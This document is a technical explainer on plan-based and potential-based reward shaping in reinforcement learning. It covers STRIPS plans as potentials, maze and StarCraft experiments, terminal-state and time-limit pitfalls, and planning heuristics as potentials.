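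With full knowledge of the task, many more rewards become acceptable. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all of them. A new reward r₂ has the same optimal policies as r if one can find a number Ψ(s) for each state such that

E[r₂ + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every action, with equality for exactly those actions that are optimal under r. Ψ serves as the value function of the new task. For the bonus of 0.5 in the hallway example, Ψ(A) = Ψ(B) = 9 and Ψ(C) = Ψ(H) = 10 will do, with Ψ(G) = 0. Moving from A to B gives 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6, safely below 9. At a bonus of 0.9 it would give exactly 9, and the planned route would become optimal too.

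Checking the condition requires knowing the optimal actions, which the agent is supposed to find. Changes in the wider set can also alter the behaviour of an agent that chooses at random but favours better actions, with probabilities that depend exponentially on how much better they are. With the bonus of 0.5, the planned route is worse than the hallway by only 0.4 instead of 0.9, so such an agent would choose B over H 40% of the time instead of 29% (if the exponent is simply the difference in value). Skalse and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves these softer policies unchanged. The only other changes that do so are those that keep the average reward of every action the same, such as adding 1 when a move leads to one room and subtracting 1 when it leads to another, equally likely room.

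Newer methods try to keep a wider range of bonuses from changing the optimal policy, without requiring full knowledge of the task. An early method, proposed by Harutyunyan and colleagues in 2015, converts any reward into a potential that depends on the action and the time. Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this conversion can change the optimal policy, a history that Forbes and colleagues (2025) recount in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*. Behboudian's group instead proposed reducing the shaping reward during training so that it no longer affects the optimal policy by the end.

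Generalized Reward Matching, which Forbes and colleagues introduced in 2024, also cancels each bonus with a later deduction, but is more flexible about when the deduction happens. In the four rooms, a deduction of 2.78 when the agent leaves B cancels a bonus of 2.5. The deduction could instead be 3.09 one move later, when the agent enters G, since 0.81 × 3.09 is 2.5. Bahrpeyma's two conditions for preserving the optimal policy are that deductions cancel every bonus in full by the end of the episode, and that no deduction depends on bonuses the agent has yet to earn.

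The 2025 method of Forbes and colleagues drops the refund and instead corrects each bonus using the agent's current estimates of each action's value in task reward and in bonuses. If an action looks worse than average for the task, the correction lowers its bonus until the action also looks worse overall. In Montezuma's Revenge, the method kept the benefit of exploration bonuses, while earlier corrections did no better than using no bonuses. Its guarantee is weaker than the 1999 theorem in one respect, because it assumes that training settles on a stable policy, while the theorem assumes nothing about the learner.

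Lidayan and colleagues (2025) let the potential depend on everything the agent has experienced so far, not only on its current state. Bahrpeyma reports that they prove a result for ordinary reinforcement learning. If such a potential is bounded and only rises during training, the agent's best policy under the shaped reward eventually comes arbitrarily close to the true optimum.

A fixed plan needs none of these extensions, even if the potential depends on how many plan steps the agent has completed. Bahrpeyma classifies such a potential as a fixed potential over a larger state that includes the current plan step, so the original theorem applies to that larger state.

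## How is a STRIPS plan turned into a potential?

A plan-progress potential gives each state a value that rises with the number of plan steps reached. The potentials of 0, 2 and 4 for rooms A, B and C are an example. Grzes and Kudenko proposed a way to compute these values automatically, so the designer writes only the abstraction map and the STRIPS actions.

### From a list of actions to numbered states

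The method first applies the abstraction map to the start and the goal. In the flag maze, the standard planner Graphplan then finds the 16-action plan that leads from the abstract start to the abstract goal.

A list of actions can't be used directly to score states, so the method carries out the plan symbolically and records the state after each action. This gives a list of 17 symbolic states numbered from 0 to 16. It begins like this:

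| Step | Area | Flags taken |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hall A | None |
| 1 | Hall B | None |
| 2 | Room C | None |
| 3 | Room C | C |
| 4 | Room E | C |
| 5 | Room E | C, E |
| 6 | Room E | C, E, F |
| 7 | Room C | C, E, F |

The potential of a detailed state s is the number of its symbolic state in this list:

Φ(s) = step(f(s))

where f is the abstraction map. Room C appears three times, but the agent holds different flags each time, so every symbolic state has only one number.

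The discount factor in the maze is 0.99. Taking flag C moves the agent from plan step 2 to step 3 and earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97. Each move inside room C after that earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 3 − 3 = −0.03, whether the agent walks towards the door of room E or away from it. Because the potential is constant within a plan step, the agent has to find each door and flag by trial and error.

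### States outside the plan

The plan covers 17 of the 448 symbolic states. The simplest choice is to give all the others a potential of zero, but this heavily penalizes leaving the plan. If the agent has taken flag C and goes back to hall B instead of on to room E, the penalty is 3, because hall B with flag C is not in the plan. From step 15, the penalty would be 15. If the plan's next step turns out to be impossible, the agent may stay where it is, because every other way out has a penalty.

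Grzes and Kudenko instead let a state outside the plan keep the potential of the last plan state the agent visited. The agent then loses 0.03 when it goes back to hall B, the same as for a move inside room C, so it is free to look for a better route. It can also rejoin the plan at a later step. For example, if the agent walks past flag C, collects E and F, and then comes back for C, it rejoins the plan at step 7. Its potential rises from 2 to 7, and it earns 4.93.

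Under this rule, the same state can have different potentials on different visits. The plan takes flag E before flag F, so being in room E with C and F but not E is outside it. An agent that collected F before C arrives there with a potential of 2, while one that followed the plan to step 4 and then took F arrives with 4. Potentials that keep changing can disturb the convergence of the value estimates, so Grzes and Kudenko added an array called Max, which stores one number for each symbolic state outside the plan. The complete rule is:

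1. If the symbolic state is in the plan, return its step number and remember it as "last".
2. If it is not in the plan and "last" is higher than the number stored for it in Max, store "last" there and return it.
3. Otherwise return the stored number and set "last" to it.

In the example, the stored number rises from 2 to 4 the first time the agent arrives by the better route. After that, the state's potential is 4 whichever route the agent takes. Entries never decrease and cannot exceed 16, so the array eventually stops changing. From then on, Φ depends only on the current state, as the 1999 theorem requires.

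Devlin and Kudenko (2016) describe the rule without the array in *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They treat the result as a dynamic potential, one that changes during learning, and rely on their 2012 proof that the guarantee extends to such potentials. They also set the potential of every final state to 0, which is necessary for the guarantee to hold when episodes end.

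### How large should the steps be?

In the 2008 method the potential rises by 1 per plan step, whatever the goal is worth. Devlin and Kudenko multiply the step number by a scaling factor:

ω = maximum reward / number of plan steps

With a maximum reward of 600 and a plan of nine steps, each step adds about 67, and the last plan state has a potential of 600. The maximum potential is therefore the same for long and short plans, so they can be compared fairly. If the designer doesn't know the maximum reward, Devlin and Kudenko suggest choosing ω by experiment or by how much the designer trusts the plan.

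Any value of ω leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because multiplying a potential by a constant gives another potential. But ω affects how closely the agent follows the plan during learning. By Wiewiora's equivalence, increasing ω has the same effect as giving a tabular learner higher initial value estimates for states late in the plan.

In the four rooms, the rule gives ω = 10/3 and potentials of 0, 3.3 and 6.7 for A, B and C. The true values with the hallway closed are 8.1, 9 and 10. The potential ranks the rooms correctly but is a poor estimate of their values.

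### The flag maze with a correct plan

Grzes and Kudenko tested the method on the maze with two learning algorithms, SARSA and DynaQ. DynaQ also learns a model of how the maze responds to its moves and uses it to make extra, simulated updates. They compared five kinds of shaping and repeated each setting ten times. Each run lasted 100,000 episodes with a step size of 0.1, and the share of random moves fell from 30% to 1%.

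| Shaping | Potential | SARSA | DynaQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | At most one flag in every run | 5.4 flags on average |
| Flag count | Number of flags held | Never learned to collect all six | Slower to improve than the three below |
| Abstract MDP | Value of the symbolic state | Never learned to collect all six | Among the fastest to improve |
| Plan | Step number | All six in some runs | All six in every run |
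| Plan and flag count | Sum of the two | All six in some runs | All six in every run |

Without shaping, SARSA quickly settled on taking flag D, which is in the same room as the goal, and finishing. The plan helped it overcome this problem in some runs, but the problem was much less serious for DynaQ. Because the maze is deterministic, DynaQ learns the result of a move by making it once, and its simulated updates then propagate reward information to states it has rarely visited. The plan added about half a flag on average for DynaQ, whereas it could add five for SARSA.

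A designer might write the flag count by hand, giving one point for each part of the goal achieved. It encourages the agent to go for the nearest flag and carries no information about a good order. Giving a point for each town visited in the travelling salesman problem has the same weakness, since it favours going to the nearest town next. The plan's advantage over the flag count therefore comes from the order of the flags and the rooms between them.

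### One plan or many paths?

The abstract-MDP potential uses the same knowledge as the plan. Marthi proposed the idea in 2007. The symbolic states become the states of a small MDP, which a program solves before the agent starts learning, and the value of each symbolic state serves as the potential of all the detailed states that belong to it. Since the symbolic actions in the maze always succeed, the program only has to repeat the update

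V(z) ← max [R(z, z′) + γV(z′)]

where the maximum is over the symbolic states z′ that one action can reach from z. Grzes and Kudenko chose the goal reward and the discount factor for this small MDP so that neighbouring states differed by 1, as in the plan.

With SARSA, this potential did worse than even the flag count, although it seems more informative because it gives guidance towards the goal from all 448 symbolic states instead of only along one path.

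Grzes and Kudenko attribute this to the agent having too many promising paths to choose from. The plan goes from hall B to room C first, but starting with room B or room A and collecting the other flags afterwards also takes 16 actions. The abstract-MDP potential rises along all of these routes, while the plan-progress potential rises along only one. An agent that divides its early episodes among several long routes learns none of them well, and its estimates of their returns stay far too low. The short route through flag D is easy to learn, so its estimated return soon exceeds those estimates.

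They support this with counts from one SARSA run per agent. The agent with the abstract-MDP potential visited 202 symbolic states and 6,876 detailed ones, while the agent with the plan visited 106 and 3,141. The agent with the plan spent most of its time in states on or next to the planned route, which the other agent seldom visited. They suggest extracting the best path from the solved MDP and using only that as a plan.

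The counts fit the explanation but don't establish it. They come from one run of each kind, and Grzes and Kudenko did not report testing the suggested repair, which would have shown whether the number of paths was the cause. The maze also has an unusually tempting short route. With DynaQ, the abstract-MDP potential was among the fastest, so the problem also depends on the learner.

Later results from the same kind of maze weaken the case further. *Knowledge Revision for Reinforcement Learning with Abstract MDPs* (Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2014) found that a single agent with an abstract-MDP potential could match one with a plan-based potential. False extra facts in the domain model did not hurt the abstract-MDP agent, because it still had other paths to follow. In another set of tests, solving the abstract MDP with a discount factor of 0.9 worked much better than with 0.8 or 0.99.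 The size of the potentials, as well as the number of paths, may therefore have contributed to the poor 2008 result.

For larger problems, a STRIPS planner has a practical advantage because it doesn't need a list of every symbolic state. Solving the abstract MDP by this method does, and each extra flag doubles the number of states. With 12 flags instead of six, there would be 28,672. However, an abstract MDP can easily include different costs for different actions, such as crossing a long hall or a short one, which Grzes and Kudenko concede is harder in STRIPS.

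Abstract MDPs have remained in use. *Uniform State Abstraction For Reinforcement Learning* (Burden and Kudenko, 2020) adapts a method that learns potentials for abstract states from the agent's own experience, because the original did not work well with deep learning. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) stacks several abstract MDPs instead of using one.

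### Plans for several agents

When several agents learn in the same maze, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. The usual aim is then a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can increase its return by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2011 that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, however many agents receive it.

As in the single-agent proof, shaping shifts an agent's return by a constant if the other agents' policies stay fixed, so a change of policy that didn't increase the agent's return before shaping still doesn't. But a game can have several equilibria, some much better than others, and the theorem doesn't establish which one the agents will learn.

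In Devlin and Kudenko's experiments, two agents start in different rooms of a maze with six flags. When both have reached the goal, each receives a reward of 100 for every flag the pair has collected. Each agent observes only its own position and the flags it has picked up itself. With joint plans, one planner divides the work, so one agent fetches flags A and B and the other fetches F, E, C and D. With individual plans, each agent plans as if it were alone, so both plan to collect all six flags.

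Over 30 runs, the agents with joint plans did best and consistently learned to collect all six flags. The agents with individual plans usually collected all six too, but one agent collected them alone while the other walked straight to the goal. This took longer, so discounting reduced the reward. Both kinds of plan still did significantly better than no shaping.

The individual plans collide at the second flag. Whichever agent arrives too late can't complete that step, and its potential stops rising. Devlin and Kudenko tried several ways round this:

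- Paying each agent only for its own flags made both agents take part, but the pair no longer collected all six.
- Starting every Q-value at 600, the maximum reward, made the agents explore more. They sometimes learned to divide the work as in the joint plan, though the average improvement for individual plans narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064). With 12 flags, learning became so slow that Devlin and Kudenko completed only one run.
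- Giving each agent a plan for only four flags, with two in common, made learning faster. But somebody has to decide who plans for which flags, and that already requires some coordination.

Adding a third agent in the middle of the 12-flag maze also helped. Most flags were then clearly nearest to one agent, and the three agents usually learned a sensible division of labour with only individual plans.

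Efthymiadis and colleagues later gave each of two agents its own abstract-MDP potential, and the pair did about as well as agents with a joint plan. If another agent has taken a flag, a potential with many paths still rises towards the remaining flags. Having many paths apparently distracted a lone SARSA agent in 2008, but it helps here. Many paths are useful when an agent is likely to be blocked, but a single path seems to suit an agent that can complete it and might otherwise settle for a short route.

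### A build order in StarCraft

*Using plan-based reward shaping to learn strategies in StarCraft* (Efthymiadis and Kudenko, 2013) moves the method from a maze to a commercial strategy game. The agent has to build a Battlecruiser, a powerful warship, as quickly as possible. Two of its ten actions collect minerals or gas, and the other eight each construct a building or unit. Its only reward is 1,000 for finishing the ship.

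The plan comes from the build order that expert players use: Barracks, Factory, Science Facility, Physics Lab, Starport, Control Tower, Battlecruiser. With seven steps, ω is 1,000/7, or about 143. The plan doesn't specify when to collect resources or how many workers to train. More workers bring in resources faster, but training each one uses minerals and an action.

Learning speed mattered in practice because a run of 500 games took 14 to 16 hours. Averaged over 30 runs, the SARSA agent with the plan needed about 50 actions per game after 200 games, while the agent without shaping still needed about 200 after all 500. Building the ship without training extra workers would take about 69 actions and earn a discounted reward of roughly 500 at γ = 0.99. The agent with the plan earned 550 to 600, so it had apparently learned to train extra workers, which the plan never mentions. Nobody has calculated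 the best possible result, so it isn't known whether this policy is optimal.

### Plans in deep reinforcement learning

The experiments stored the agent's estimates in tables, so they don't show how well the method works with a neural network. Grzes and Kudenko expected it to suit neural networks, because a planner can handle very large state spaces and the shaping reward doesn't depend on how the agent stores its estimates. Planners today usually read PDDL, a standard language that includes STRIPS-style actions. But it is hard to find published work from 2025 or 2026 that uses a PDDL plan as a potential in deep reinforcement learning. *Leveraging Classical Planning for Automatic Reward Densification*, a 2022 MIT course project by Kumar, McClinton and Parimi, tried this on simulated robot-arm tasks, but it appears to be unpublished and used only three runs per setting.

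Several recent methods keep the numbered steps but replace the planner. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, a language model writes a list of subgoals, and a pointer advances each time the agent completes the current subgoal. The network receives the active subgoal along with the state, and the potential depends on both. Unlike a STRIPS planner, a language model does not guarantee that each step's preconditions will hold when the agent reaches it.

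*Beyond Pixels* (2026), on learning rewards for robots from a few demonstrations, adds up a bonus R for each milestone reached:

Ψ(m) = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_m

If all the bonuses are equal, this is the plan-progress potential with ω = R. The method combines this potential with a second one that measures progress within the current stage, and it provably preserves the optimal policy if the state records the milestones.

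*PlatoLTL* (2026) also addresses the stretches between plan steps where the potential is flat. Its tasks are formulas in linear temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "reach the red zone, then the blue one". A program turns the formula into an automaton, and the potential Φ(s, q) depends on the environment state s and the automaton's stage q. Within a stage, the potential measures how close the next condition is to being true. In the flag maze, such a potential would rise as the agent approaches the door of room E.

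*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) relies less on symbols. It trains a model to estimate how much of a robot's task is complete and uses the estimate as a potential. *Learning from Less* (2025) uses a symbolic planner that can be trained with the same gradient methods as a neural network. But it rewards the agent for following the order of the plan instead of using a difference of potentials, so the 1999 theorem doesn't cover it.

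Building the abstraction map becomes a large part of the work with a robot or camera images, because a simple lookup is no longer enough. A robot has to determine from its sensors whether a fact such as "the gripper holds the block" is true. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* similarly criticizes an earlier method based on a language model for needing a hand-written translation of every state and action into text.

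## Which implementation details break the guarantee?

The 1999 theorem assumes that the potential is fixed, that the shaping reward F uses the agent's discount factor, and that the potential is zero when the task ends. A training program can violate any of these assumptions and still compute F as a difference of two potentials, so the mistake is easy to overlook.

### What an episode leaves behind

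The discounted shaping rewards along any path cancel except at its two ends. If an episode has n moves and a return of U under the task's own reward, its return with shaping is therefore

U + γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀)

This is the central result of *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017), which points out that the agent can't influence Φ(s₀) but can influence where and when the episode ends. In an episodic task, unlike an endless one, the middle term doesn't vanish, and it rewards the agent for finishing in a state with a high potential.

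In his example, a state has two exits, one to a goal worth 0 with a potential of 1,000 and the other to a goal worth 100 with a potential of 10. If the first state has a potential of 0, shaping makes the exits worth 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the goal worth 0 gives the higher shaped return whenever γ is above about 0.1.

A plan can create the same problem with a single goal. In the four rooms with the hallway H, suppose a counter records how many plan steps the agent has completed in order, and each step adds k to the potential. The agent reaches G with a count of three by the planned route and zero by the hallway. If the program keeps these potentials at G, shaping adds 3kγ³, or 2.187k, to the return of the planned route and nothing to that of the hallway. Without shaping, the hallway's return is higher by 0.9, so the optimal policy changes once k exceeds 0.9/2.187, or about 0.41. With k =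 2, as in the earlier examples, the planned route has a return of 12.47 against 9 for the hallway.

Setting the terminal potential (the potential of the state in which an episode ends) to zero fixes this. Moving from C to G then gives a shaping reward of −2k, which cancels what the agent gained on the way. Bahrpeyma gives the more general condition that whatever remains at the end must not depend on the agent's actions, and a potential of zero is the standard way to ensure this.

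One similar-looking fix, which Grześ had proposed in his doctoral thesis, gives no shaping reward for the final move. It doesn't work because it only moves the problem back by one state. The planned route still keeps γ² × 2k, or 1.62k, in shaping reward, and its return overtakes the hallway's at k = 0.56.

The other is to give all terminal states the same non-zero potential. With discounting, this favours whichever ending comes sooner. In the earlier example, the goal is 20 moves away and worth 1.35 from the start, while a pit in the next cell ends the episode with no reward. A terminal potential of 2 adds 1.8 to the value of falling into the pit but only 0.24 to the value of walking to the goal, so the pit becomes the better choice.

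For the same reason, a designer who adds a constant c to the potentials must leave the terminal ones at zero. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) calculates that each ordinary move then earns c(1 − γ) less and the final move earns c less, which comes to −c per completed episode. The paper also notes that negative potentials make the final shaping reward positive, which can make a dead end look attractive to a learner at first.

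Grzes and Kudenko did not state in 2008 what potential they gave the end of an episode. Their formula, applied literally, would give 16 to an agent that finishes the plan and usually much less to one that walks straight to the goal with flag D. The returns in their charts run into the hundreds, so a difference of at most 16 probably didn't decide the results. With a correct plan, it would also have pushed the agent in the right direction. Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016) explicitly set the potential of all terminal states to zero in *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*.

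Grześ also describes how a leftover potential is useful in R-max. This algorithm builds a model of the environment and treats every state it hasn't explored enough as extremely valuable. Its calculations stop at those states, so they behave like terminal states. If they all had a potential of zero, shaping would not affect where the agent explores. Grześ proves that the designer can give the underexplored states any non-negative potential without losing the algorithm's guarantee of efficient learning, provided the real terminal states keep a potential of zero once the agent knows them.

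### Does a time limit end the task?

Most training programs also stop an episode after a fixed number of moves, wherever the agent is. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) describes the result as a bias, because the last state depends on the policy. In *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning*, Müller, Berg and Kudenko (2023) therefore set the potential to zero at a forced stop as well as at the goal. A state keeps its usual potential when the agent only passes through it.

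The leftover is small when discounted to the start of a long episode. With γ = 0.99, it is at most 3.9% of the largest potential after 324 moves, and about two billionths after 2,000 moves, the limit Müller and colleagues used. But a learner such as Q-learning updates its estimate for the last move using only one step of lookahead, so the leftover is hardly discounted in that update.

Whether zero is right depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes tasks that end at the limit from tasks in which the limit only divides training into episodes. In the first case, no reward can follow the last move, and the agent needs to know how much time remains. In the second, the agent should still add its estimate of the last state's future value, as if the episode had continued.

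A task that ends at a time limit and a task that is only interrupted by one can have different optimal policies. In one example grid, the agent can reach a goal worth 50 in one corner or a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gives a reward of -1, and the episode stops after three moves. An agent that knows the remaining time learns to go to the nearest goal if it can get there in time and otherwise to stand still. An agent that treats the stop as an interruption learns to head for the goal worth 50, however far away it is.

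Shaping adds a second decision, which has to match the first. Suppose the limit stops the episode just after the agent moves from B, which has a potential of 2, to C, which has a potential of 4. Without a limit, this move has a Q-value of 9 before shaping and 7 after, and C has a value of 6 after shaping. The table shows the target, which is the number the learner shifts its estimate towards.

| At the stop | Potential of C set to 0 | Potential of C kept at 4 |
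|---|---|---|
| No future value added | −2 | 1.6 |
| Future value added | −2 + 0.9 × 6 = 3.4 | 1.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 7 |

If the task really ends, the move is worth 0 under the task's reward and −2 after shaping, so the top left entry is correct. If the stop is an interruption, the correct target is 7, the bottom right entry. The other two entries are each off by γΦ(C), which is 3.6. The programmer should therefore set the potential to zero and add no future value when the task ends, and keep both the potential and the future value when it is interrupted.

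Treating the stop as an interruption usually suits a planning task, because the goal would still be there if training continued. Pardo and colleagues used this approach without shaping to train a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of only 200 steps, and the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps.

Such details may explain one negative result about plans. Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati reported in 2022 that plan-based shaping was unreliable when the plan was faulty. Müller and colleagues found that this shaping could match Guan's own method if the potential met the formal requirements, including being zero at the end of every episode. However, they also changed how quickly the learners reduced their random moves, and in the simplest environment that change alone made Q-learning work well without a plan, so the comparison doesn't show how much the terminal potentials contributed.

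### Potentials that change during training

If a program revises the potential while the agent learns, for instance after replanning, the order of its calculations matters. Suppose the program gives a room its potential of 2 or 4 only while that room is the plan's next target, and drops the potential to 0 once the agent arrives. The agent receives 1.8 for entering B. If the program looks up Φ(B) again when the agent leaves, it gets 0 and subtracts nothing. The reward for entering B is then an ordinary subgoal bonus, as is the reward for entering C. Together they add 5.04 to the planned route, far more than the 0.9 needed to make it better than the hallway.

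Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, give the rule that prevents this:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time it arrives in s′. The program has to store the potential it used on arrival and subtract that same number on departure. Each potential is then added once and subtracted once, so the terms cancel as before, however often the potential changes in between.

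In Devlin and Kudenko's maze experiments, agents learned the shortest route, 41 moves, even though the potential never settled. Researchers had previously thought that the potential must settle before the agent can. In one version, each cell got a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. In another, the random potential ranged from 0 to the distance to the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. Across 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, the agents learned the route in both versions, though more slowly than without shaping.

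The test is less demanding than it sounds. In the first version, every cell has an average potential of 25 and there is no discounting, so the average shaping reward is zero and the agent only has to cope with noise. In the second, the average potential is half the distance to the goal, which is equivalent to a fixed, misleading potential with added noise. A cell's potential does not depend on the agent's path in either version.

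Devlin and Kudenko's other test was a game for two agents. The first agent can choose a safe branch worth 5 or a risky one, in which the pair earns 10 if their next choices match and loses 10 if they don't. Devlin and Kudenko gave the losing state the highest potentials, between 35 and 50, and the agents still never settled on it. Grześ uses almost the same game to show that this result depends on how the game ends. If the program stops after two moves and the losing state keeps a large enough potential, losing on purpose becomes a new Nash equilibrium. In Devlin and Kudenko's version the agents keep playing, so they lose the added potential when they leave that state.

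Shaping with a changing potential is also not equivalent to choosing different initial value estimates. Wiewiora's equivalence holds for a fixed potential, but no initial estimate can reproduce a later change.

### Remembered progress

A plan counter that never goes down makes the potential depend on the agent's history. To handle this, *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaces the state with h, the list of all states visited so far, and uses F = γΦ(h′) − Φ(h). The shaping rewards still cancel along every path.

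The learner can still go wrong if its table lists only rooms. Suppose k = 3, the hallway is closed, and the agent has learned the planned route. Its estimates are 4 for moving from C to G, 6 for moving from B to C and 8.1 for moving from A to B. Now it happens to step back from B to A. The counter still stands at one, so A has a potential of 3 and the step earns 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3. The learner adds the discounted value of A and arrives at

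−0.3 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 6.99

This is more than 6, so going back to A looks better than going on to C. The 8.1 is too high for a second visit to A because it includes 2.7 for completing the first plan step, which the agent can't earn again in the same episode. The agent's table uses the same estimate for both visits. When the agent returns to B and earns −0.3 instead of 2.7, the estimate for A falls, but the first move of the next episode raises it again. The agent can therefore keep turning back in some episodes however long it trains.

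Adding the counter to the agent's state solves the problem. The table then has separate entries for "A, nothing completed" and "A, first step completed", and going back to A has its correct shaped value of 7.29 − 3 = 4.29. This makes the table larger, with up to one copy of each state for every value of the counter.

The flag maze needs less extra memory, because the agent's position and flags determine the plan step whenever the agent is on the plan. Off the plan, the potential depends on the last plan state visited, which isn't part of the agent's state. Unless the Max array has fixed these potentials, the method relies on the 2012 theorem. That theorem shows that returns keep their order, but its shaped Q-values depend on time as well as state, and an ordinary table has only one entry for each state and action.

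### The discount factor

The γ in the shaping reward must be the one the agent uses in its updates. A common mistake is to leave it out and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward. The agent then receives (1 − γ)Φ(s′) more than it should on every move, a small bonus for being in a high-potential state.

In the hallway example with γ = 0.9, this adds 0.1k for entering B and 0.18k for entering C, or 0.28k in total. The planned route becomes optimal once k exceeds 3.21. Devlin and Kudenko's scaling rule gives k = 3.33 here, so a designer who followed it would get the wrong policy. With k above 6.8, the optimal policy would be to go back and forth between B and C forever.

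Reward functions written by language models can have this fault too. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) reports that its generated rewards do not enforce the discount correction and may include stagnation penalties, so it claims no guarantee for them.

Changing the agent's γ to match the shaping reward is unsafe because it changes the task. Suppose one goal gives a reward of 10 and is three moves away, and another gives 20 and is ten moves away. With γ = 0.9, the nearer goal has the higher discounted reward (8.1 against 7.7), but with γ = 0.99, the farther goal does (18.3 against 9.8). Müller and colleagues reject raising γ to accommodate longer plans for this reason.

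Without discounting, the correct shaping reward is the plain difference in potential between successive states, and the rule for terminal states is slightly looser. Grześ shows that goal states can then share any constant potential, because it adds the same amount to every completed episode. Different potentials would still bias the agent towards some goals over others. The potential left over when an episode hits a time limit also becomes a more serious problem, because it no longer shrinks as episodes get longer.

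### A test for the shaping code

The cancelling sum gives a programmer a quick check. Record the shaping rewards F₀, F₁, F₂, … along a path and add them up with the agent's own discount factor:

S = F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + …

For a complete episode, S should equal −Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent took. For a loop of n moves from state s back to itself, S should equal (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), which is zero only if Φ(s) is zero or there is no discounting. Room A has a potential of 0, so every sum in the table below should be zero. Rooms B and C have potentials of 2 and 4. The potential depends on remembered progress only in the last row.

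| Fault in the code | Planned route | Hallway | Loop A→B→A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counter's potential kept at G | 4.37 | 0 | 0 |
| No shaping reward for the last move | 3.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Potential drops to 0 before departure | 5.04 | 0 | 1.8 |
| γ left out of F | 0.56 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Counter missing from the agent's state | 0 | 0 | 1.62 |

The programmer needs to check both the loop and complete episodes, because the loop does not reveal the two faults at the end of the episode and complete episodes do not reveal the missing counter. A loop is closed only when the agent's entire state returns to its starting value. The last row reveals the fault because the agent's state returns to its starting value but the potential does not.

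When an episode stops at a time limit, the correct value of S depends on whether the task really ends there. If it does, S should again be −Φ(s₀). If the limit only interrupts the task, S should be γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀). In that case, the programmer also has to check that the learner adds the future value of the last state, because omitting it is an error in the update rule and doesn't show up in the shaping rewards.

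## Can a planner's heuristic serve as the potential?

In the flag maze, the plan covers only 17 of 448 symbolic states, so Grzes and Kudenko needed an extra rule for the rest. A planning heuristic needs no such rule, because it estimates the distance to the goal from any state. Planners use these estimates to decide which states to search first. If h(s) is the estimate for state s, −h(s) is an obvious choice of potential, since it rises as the estimate falls.

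In the examples below, every action costs 1, so the true remaining cost is the fewest actions needed to reach the goal. Calculating it exactly would mean solving the planning problem, so planners estimate it by solving an easier problem.

### Planning without delete lists

Delete relaxation makes the problem easier by emptying every action's delete list, so a fact stays true once it becomes true. A robot that moves from room A to room B is then in both rooms at once and never has to go back. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) credits the idea to McDermott (1996) and to Bonet, Loerincs and Geffner (1997).

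The TDDD48 Online Textbook's *Delete relaxation* chapter explains that every real plan still works in the relaxed problem, so the lowest-cost relaxed plan never has a higher cost than the lowest-cost real one. But finding the lowest-cost relaxed plan is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly on every problem. Planners therefore use rougher estimates, such as h_max, h_add and h_FF.

Suppose a robot in room A has to take two flags from room B and return to A. It needs four actions: one to move to B, two to take the flags and one to move back.

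All three estimates start from a cost for each fact. A fact that is already true costs 0. Any other fact costs 1 for the cheapest action that adds it, plus the cost of that action's preconditions. From room A, robot_in(B) costs 1. Each flag costs 2, because the robot has to be in B to take it. The robot is already in A, so that part of the goal costs 0.

h_max is the largest cost among the goal facts, which is 2. h_add is the sum of those costs, which is 4. To compute h_FF, the planner traces back which actions would produce the missing goal facts and counts each action once. It counts one move and two takes, so h_FF is 3.

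A program can do all this quickly by building up facts in layers, as *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2023) describes. The first layer holds the facts that are true now, and each later layer adds whatever one more round of actions can make true, until nothing new appears. If a goal fact never appears, the estimate is infinite.

The table shows the robot's progress along the best route. The last row shows a mistake, in which the robot takes one flag and goes back to A too early.

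| Robot in | Flags taken | True cost | h_max | h_add | h_FF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The move to B brings the robot one action closer to the goal, but h_FF stays at 3. The relaxed plan no longer includes the move to B, but it now includes a move to A, because the robot has left A and must finish there.

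On the best route, h_add is exact only because two errors cancel. It counts the move to B twice, once for each flag, and leaves out the move back. With three flags in B, it would be 6, while the true cost would be 5. According to Helmert and Röger's lecture notes, *Delete Relaxation*, h_add typically overcounts, while h_max is often too low because it reflects only the highest-cost chain of actions, which may be a small part of the plan.

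A cruder heuristic counts the goal facts that are still false. *Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning* (2023) lists it as the goal-count heuristic, and the hand-written flag count in the maze worked in much the same way. In this example, the goal-count value rises from 2 to 3 when the robot correctly moves to B.

### What the errors cost

These errors can't change which route is best, because they cancel along the path like any other part of a potential.

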